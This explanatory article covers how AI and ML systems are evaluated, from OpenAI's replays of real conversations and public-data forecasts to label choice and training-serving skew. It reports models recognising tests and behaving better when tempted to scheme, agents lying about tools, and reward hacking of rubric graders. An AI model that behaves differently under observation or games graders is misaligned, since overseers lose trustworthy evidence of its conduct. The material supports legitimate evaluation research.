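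The sample is also limited to people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Privacy is a good reason for some of these limits, but people who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters. The accuracy of the forecasts for conversations outside the sample is unknown.

### Replaying agents that use tools

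An agent that edits files or sends messages is harder to replay, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff.

The invented responses were unconvincing at first. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services. This raised the figure to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

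The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed faults that a different model or a person would notice. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions gives better evidence for the simulator, because it produced rates of bad behaviour close to the real ones. Forecasting a new agent's behaviour is still a harder test, because the agent may take actions that the simulator can't answer with help from the old session.

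### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only the developer has the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers had newer OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates from private data.

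Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions this accurate can tell a common problem from a very rare one, but are a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

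WildChat's conversations are short, and about 3 per cent contain only a greeting. They were least useful for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other kinds. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for such dishonest behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

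Only OpenAI could check which of the public forecasts to trust, because the comparison required its private rates. Outside groups that use WildChat today benefit from that comparison. However, it covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat comes from users of OpenAI's older models, so forecasts from WildChat may be less accurate for other companies' models.

### Why teams still need artificial tests

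OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an example. A team would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance. A service with hundreds of millions of users would produce such failures regularly, even if its ordinary tests never showed one.

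An artificial test can put a model in a dangerous situation without waiting for one to arise in use. A tester can write a request for help with a weapon, or give an agent an opportunity to deceive the people supervising it. The tester can also test the model with tools that no customer has yet. The result shows what the model may do in that situation, but not how often the situation will arise.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For standard tests, including ordinary coding benchmarks, the figure was 98.9 to 100 per cent. The model referred to being tested in its reasoning in 26.8 per cent of cases when the tests were designed to tempt it into scheming, compared with 0.018 per cent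 in real use.

Artificial tests can still rank models much as ordinary conversations do. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results covered 11 of the same models, and they agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs. One explanation is that ordinary conversations contain signs of how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll consider more cautious, is that common faults such as making things up largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, neither ranking is much help in predicting rare disasters, and a team should look at Petri's results for each serious behaviour separately.

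The two kinds of test can also be combined. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations concern medicines, and the model gives dangerous advice in one in every thousand of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 on medicines and probably no more than two failures. A team that instead replayed 50,000 conversations about medicines would see about 50 failures. It could then multiply the failure rate in those conversations by 1 per cent to estimate the overall rate, one in 100,000, far more precisely than from the random sample. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures, but it helps only if the team can tell beforehand which conversations are risky.

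## How can a team check its metric and its data?

Suppose a software company is building a support assistant that reads each ticket (a customer's request for help) and drafts a reply. A model then decides whether to send the draft to the customer or pass the ticket to a human agent. The company should first decide what this model ought to predict, because no automatic check will detect that it chose the wrong label to predict.

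### Choosing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues advise in their *Playbook* starting from the decision. People who use a model may call it a "risk engine" without knowing which column of the data it predicts, so a reviewer has to ask what they decide with it. Here the decision is whether to send the draft, and the ideal label is whether the draft would solve the customer's problem. No column records that. But in a pilot, agents glanced over each draft and sent it, which left three candidates:

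- the customer didn't write again within a week;
- the customer gave the reply four or five stars;
- an experienced agent later judged the reply correct and complete.

Each label has a flaw. Customers who give up are also silent, few customers leave star ratings, and agents' time is expensive. As in the health-cost experiment, the team should train models on more than one label and compare what the resulting models select.

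Suppose one model is trained on silence and another on the agents' judgements, and each picks the 3,000 most promising of 10,000 held-out tickets. They agree on 2,200, so each model has 800 picks that the other lacks. The team draws 100 at random from each set of 800 and gives the drafts to reviewers who don't know which model chose them. The reviewers approve 55 of the silence model's picks and 85 of the other model's. Training on the agents' judgements would therefore send about 240 more good replies in every 3,000 (800 × 0.3), give or take about 100.

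Other agents may share the blind spots of those who supplied the labels, so the company could also ask those 200 customers whether their problem went away. Zinkevich warns in Rule 23 that employees are too close to a product to stand in for its users. In Rule 24 he recommends measuring, before any experiment, how much a new model's results differ from the current one's, because the experiment will show little if they hardly differ.

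When the best label is impractical to collect for every case, a team can collect it for some cases and use those to validate a label that is easier to get. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes a data scientist who wanted to know whether changes to mathematics software helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a few schools. The data scientist trained a model to estimate reading ability from an early lesson, checked its estimates against the available scores, and then used it for all students.

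### Setting limits

The company wants to raise the share of tickets it solves without an agent. Ng advises improving one measure and setting limits on the others, so the company could require that no more than 1 reply in 500 promises a refund the customer isn't due, and that customers wait no longer than before to reach a person.

Checking that a rare error stays below a limit takes a large sample. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of false promises is below 1 in 500, the team would need to check about 1,500 replies and find none.

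Some complaints start out vague, such as agents saying that the replies sound curt. Zinkevich's Rule 27 is to measure the problem before trying to fix it, by having people rate a sample of the replies.

An average can also hide a failure in one group. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, describes a hypothetical release that raises overall accuracy by 1 per cent while accuracy in one country drops by 50 per cent. It suggests two limits on the error for each important group. For example, the error must stay below 5 per cent and must not rise by more than 1 point since the last release.

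### Keeping some measures out of training

A team also needs measures that it doesn't train on, because a model can improve on its training score while getting worse in other ways. In *MEND* (2026), researchers trained an image generator on a single automatic score for beauty. That score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, but the results on every other measure fell sharply. Training on a different score raised that score and the other quality measures, but the variety of the images fell by more than half.

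A team can use such a measure to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained with a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should cover, to answer medical questions. Its held-out score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined over the next 360 steps, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent.

The held-out measure has to catch faults that the proxy misses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on rubric scores from one language model and had three stronger models check the same answers. With a weak grader in training, the share of newly credited points that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. A stronger grader kept it between 15 and 21 per cent. Even with the stronger grader, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the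 original model's answers to the trained model's, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. If the support company trains on a checklist such as "apologises" and "names the next step", a better grader with the same checklist won't detect that the replies have stopped helping.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no extra judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team compares how likely the model was to write them with the rubric and how likely it would have been without it. In all four main runs, these two likelihoods were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

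*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring again, after optimisation, how well the proxy agrees with independent judgements on a fixed reference set. The support team could keep 300 tickets as this set and have people judge each new version's replies to them. If the automatic grader agreed with people on 85 per cent of replies at first and on 70 per cent now, a higher average grade is weaker evidence of better replies than it was before. A team that has run many experiments can also check which measures predicted the outcomes that took longer to appear.

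### How many held-out requirements are enough?

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats this as a sampling problem. It represents what people want as a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss, kind of case and limit on the average loss. One requirement might be that at most 10 per cent of replies to billing questions in Spanish contain an error. A model gets no credit for beating a limit, so excellent replies about passwords can't make up for bad ones about refunds. The team trains the model on some requirements, then tests it on others drawn at random.

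Suppose the team wants to catch a model that breaks more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, and accepts a chance δ of missing one. It is enough to test:

- 2 × log(1/δ)/ε requirements, rounded up;
- log 2/(2γ²) cases for each, rounded up.

With ε and γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the team draws 60 requirements at random and tests the model on 35 tickets for each, or 2,100 tickets in total. The model must pass all 60. If it breaks a requirement by more than 10 points, 35 tickets have at least a 50 per cent chance of exposing the failure. If it breaks more than 10 per cent of requirements by that much, each draw has at least a 5 per cent chance of exposing a failure, so the chance of passing all 60 is below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The size of the model doesn't matter, because the team chooses the model before the test and doesn't change it.

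Even a good model can easily fail this test. A model with a 5 per cent error rate, half the limit in the billing example, would pass a single 35-ticket test about 90 per cent of the time, but it would pass all of 60 such tests only about once in 400 attempts. A team would therefore need many more tickets per requirement, or a model with error rates far below the limits.

Estimating how much worse the model does on new requirements than on those from training is even harder. The simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate this gap to within 0.1 on the paper's scale with the same confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, for any method, halving the permitted error multiplies the number needed by at least about four in the worst case.

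The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements the team draws from. If that collection leaves out refunds, passing the test is no evidence of how the model handles them. A hundred near-copies of one requirement test little more than a single copy would. A team that changes its model after a failure also needs new requirements for the next test.

### Finding conversations worth reading

A team has to look at real conversations to find faults that nobody thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI chooses which conversations to look at. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, consider whether the chatbot caused it, and group the faults they find. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

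In one example, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows without a backup. The mistake would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't complained.

OpenAI uses worsening mood only to decide where to look for problems, not as a training target. Training on mood would reward the support assistant if it kept customers cheerful by promising refunds. When mood only guides a search, a misleading signal wastes some of the reader's time but doesn't change the model.

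The search will still miss most faults. Suppose customers' mood worsens in 400 of 10,000 conversations, and 10 per cent of those contain a fault, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Then 40 of the 400 contain a fault, as do 480 of the other 9,600. The search finds new kinds of fault quickly, but the company needs a random sample to learn how common faults are. To forecast the fault rate for a new version, it could replay old conversations, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation.

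### Data mismatch or overfitting?

Suppose the metric is sound, but the model does much worse on live tickets than in testing. One part of the assistant sorts tickets by topic, and the team trained it mainly on posts from the company's public forum. To find the cause, Ng would hold back some of the forum posts from training as a *training-development set*, which contains the same kind of data as the training set. The ordinary development set contains only live tickets.

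In Ng's example, the error is 1 per cent on the training set, 1.5 per cent on the training-development set and 10 per cent on the development set. The model handles new examples like its training examples almost as well as the training examples themselves, so overfitting explains only half a point. The other 8.5 points come from the change in data, and more forum posts would do little to reduce them. If the errors were 1, 5 and 5 per cent, overfitting would be the problem. If they were 10, 11 and 12 per cent, the model would be failing to learn even its training examples.

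This reasoning assumes that people can sort live tickets almost perfectly. If experienced agents got 9 per cent of them wrong, the live tickets would simply be harder.

After finding a mismatch, Ng would read about 100 of the errors. Suppose 60 of them are on tickets that contain pasted error logs, which are rare in forum posts. Fixing all 60 could at best reduce the error from 10 to 4 per cent. The team could collect more tickets with logs or paste logs into forum posts, but artificial data can be less varied than they look. Ng's example is a speech system trained on 1,000 hours of clear speech mixed with a single repeated hour of car noise. A person may not notice the repetition, but the model can overfit to that hour.

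### Recording what the model receives

A model's inputs in use can also differ from its training data, even when the training tickets came from the right place. Zinkevich's Rules 28 to 37 mostly cover this *training-serving skew*. He traces it to code that prepares the data differently in training and in use, changes in the data over time, and the model's influence on its own data.

Suppose one input is the number of tickets the customer has sent before. If an engineer looks this up in today's customer table, the count for an old ticket will include tickets the customer sent later (Rule 31). The model then learns from information it won't have in use. Rule 29 is to save the inputs when the model uses them and train on those records. YouTube's home page improved significantly when its team began doing this. If a team can't save all the inputs, the rule is to save at least a small share for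 comparison. Rule 32 is to use the same code in training and in use wherever possible.

Felipe Almeida of the digital bank Nubank explains how to monitor differences between training and live data. Engineers use an ID to match the training and live versions of each example, then chart how often the two versions agree on each input. They also check how large the differences are, since many tiny ones may be only rounding. In one of his examples, an input counted purchases over 30 days in training but over 15 days in use. A team can run these checks before launch in *shadow mode*, where the model makes live predictions that nobody acts on.

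If the team splits its tickets at random, complaints about a single outage may end up in both the training and test sets. Rule 33 avoids this by testing on later data, for example by training on tickets up to 5 January and testing on those from 6 January onwards. Rule 30 applies when a team has more data than it can use. If the company keeps a random 30 per cent of its routine tickets, it should give each one a weight of 10/3, so that their total weight stays the same.

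Rule 37 is to measure each source of skew separately. Suppose the error is 4 per cent on training tickets, 5 per cent on held-out tickets from the same weeks, 7 per cent on the next day's tickets and 12 per cent in live use. The rise from 4 to 5 is ordinary overfitting, and the rise from 5 to 7 suggests that some inputs go out of date quickly. The rise from 7 to 12 is probably a bug, because the same ticket should get the same answer in testing and in use.

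### When the model shapes its own data

Suppose the company also has a filter that discards 75 per cent of spam tickets. If the team retrains the filter on the tickets that get through, it will have almost no examples of the spam the filter already catches. Rule 34 is to let a random 1 per cent of all traffic past the filter and train on that. The filter still stops at least 74 per cent of spam, and agents see only 3 per cent more of it. If the filter stopped 95 per cent, agents would see 19 per cent more spam, so Zinkevich considers the method less practical in that case. If the team only wants to measure the filter's performance, 0.1 per cent of traffic or less may be enough.

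The assistant also suggests help articles to agents, who click most often on whichever is at the top. Under Rule 36, the team gives the model each article's position as an input during training, then sets that input to the same value for every article when the model is in use. Suppose agents click on article A 30 per cent of the time in first place and on article B 15 per cent of the time in third. If the model has learned that first place adds 20 points compared with third, it will rank B above A. It can learn this only if articles have appeared in different positions.

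Changing the ranking also changes which clicks the team will collect next. Rule 35 lists ways to favour what has already worked for the model, such as ignoring an article's general popularity so that a popular page about passwords doesn't appear under every ticket. But a system that relies on past clicks may never show a new article, even if an A/B test found the system as good as the old one. Rule 28 warns about this, and Zinkevich admits that the only real test, training the system only on data collected while it is in use, is very difficult.

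The same loop affects the replies. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts from the assistant are wrong, and agents correct 6 but send the other 4 unchanged. If the team treats the replies agents sent as the right answers, it will measure an error rate of 6 per cent instead of 10, and the next model will learn the 4 uncorrected mistakes. The company can record which replies began as drafts and have agents answer a small random share of tickets without a draft. This takes some of the agents' time, but it gives the team test examples that the drafts haven't influenced.

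### A checklist for the whole system

Breck and colleagues' checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four totals, so a team can raise it only by improving its weakest area. If the support team has 5 points for data, 4 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, it scores 1, which indicates possible "serious holes in reliability".

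The list covers several of Zinkevich's rules and also includes checks of whether a simpler model would do as well and how fast the model goes out of date. It is weaker on the choice of label. One test measures whether offline scores track results with users, but a system could pass nearly all the others while predicting the wrong thing.

### What the checks cost

Support tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes passwords. Breck and colleagues recommend controlling access to training data as tightly as access to the original records, and testing that deletions requested by users carry through to the training data and any models trained on it. Zinkevich notes in Rule 2 that permission to collect data is easier to get early in a project. OpenAI's search for worsening mood, like Deployment Simulation, uses only conversations from people whose settings allow it, which makes the sample less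 representative.

Live tests can also harm customers. Breck and colleagues suggest checking that an offline score matters by giving a small group of users a deliberately worse model. That may be acceptable for ranking help articles, but it is hard to justify for replies about someone's bill. Shadow mode avoids this risk but can't show how customers react. When a team does go live, it can start with a small share of traffic, increase it gradually, and practise returning to the old version before an emergency requires it.

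A new company has no support tickets. Zinkevich's Rule 1 is to launch without machine learning, and he guesses that simple rules achieve about half of what a model would. The support desk could match keywords to standard replies and record the results. Breck and colleagues describe a Google group that couldn't afford human labels, so it trained a model on the output of its own simple rules. Human raters considered the rules good and the model much better.

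### How many teams do this?

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google. No more than 80 per cent of the teams used any one test on the list, though at least half had done some work on most of the tests. The check for training-serving skew was among the least common, even though it had caused problems for many teams. One team realised during its interview that it had no way to tell if its worldwide service was failing in a single country. The interviews are old and come from one company with unusually good tools, so they are a poor guide to how common these checks are elsewhere.

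For *Measurement as Bricolage*, researchers interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care in 2023, recruiting them through their own professional networks. Several had firm cut-offs for accuracy; one would continue with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. The interviewees were more flexible about whether the label measured the right thing, probably because no single number captures that.

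One team built a model to find clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team couldn't find a way around this mismatch and gave up the project.
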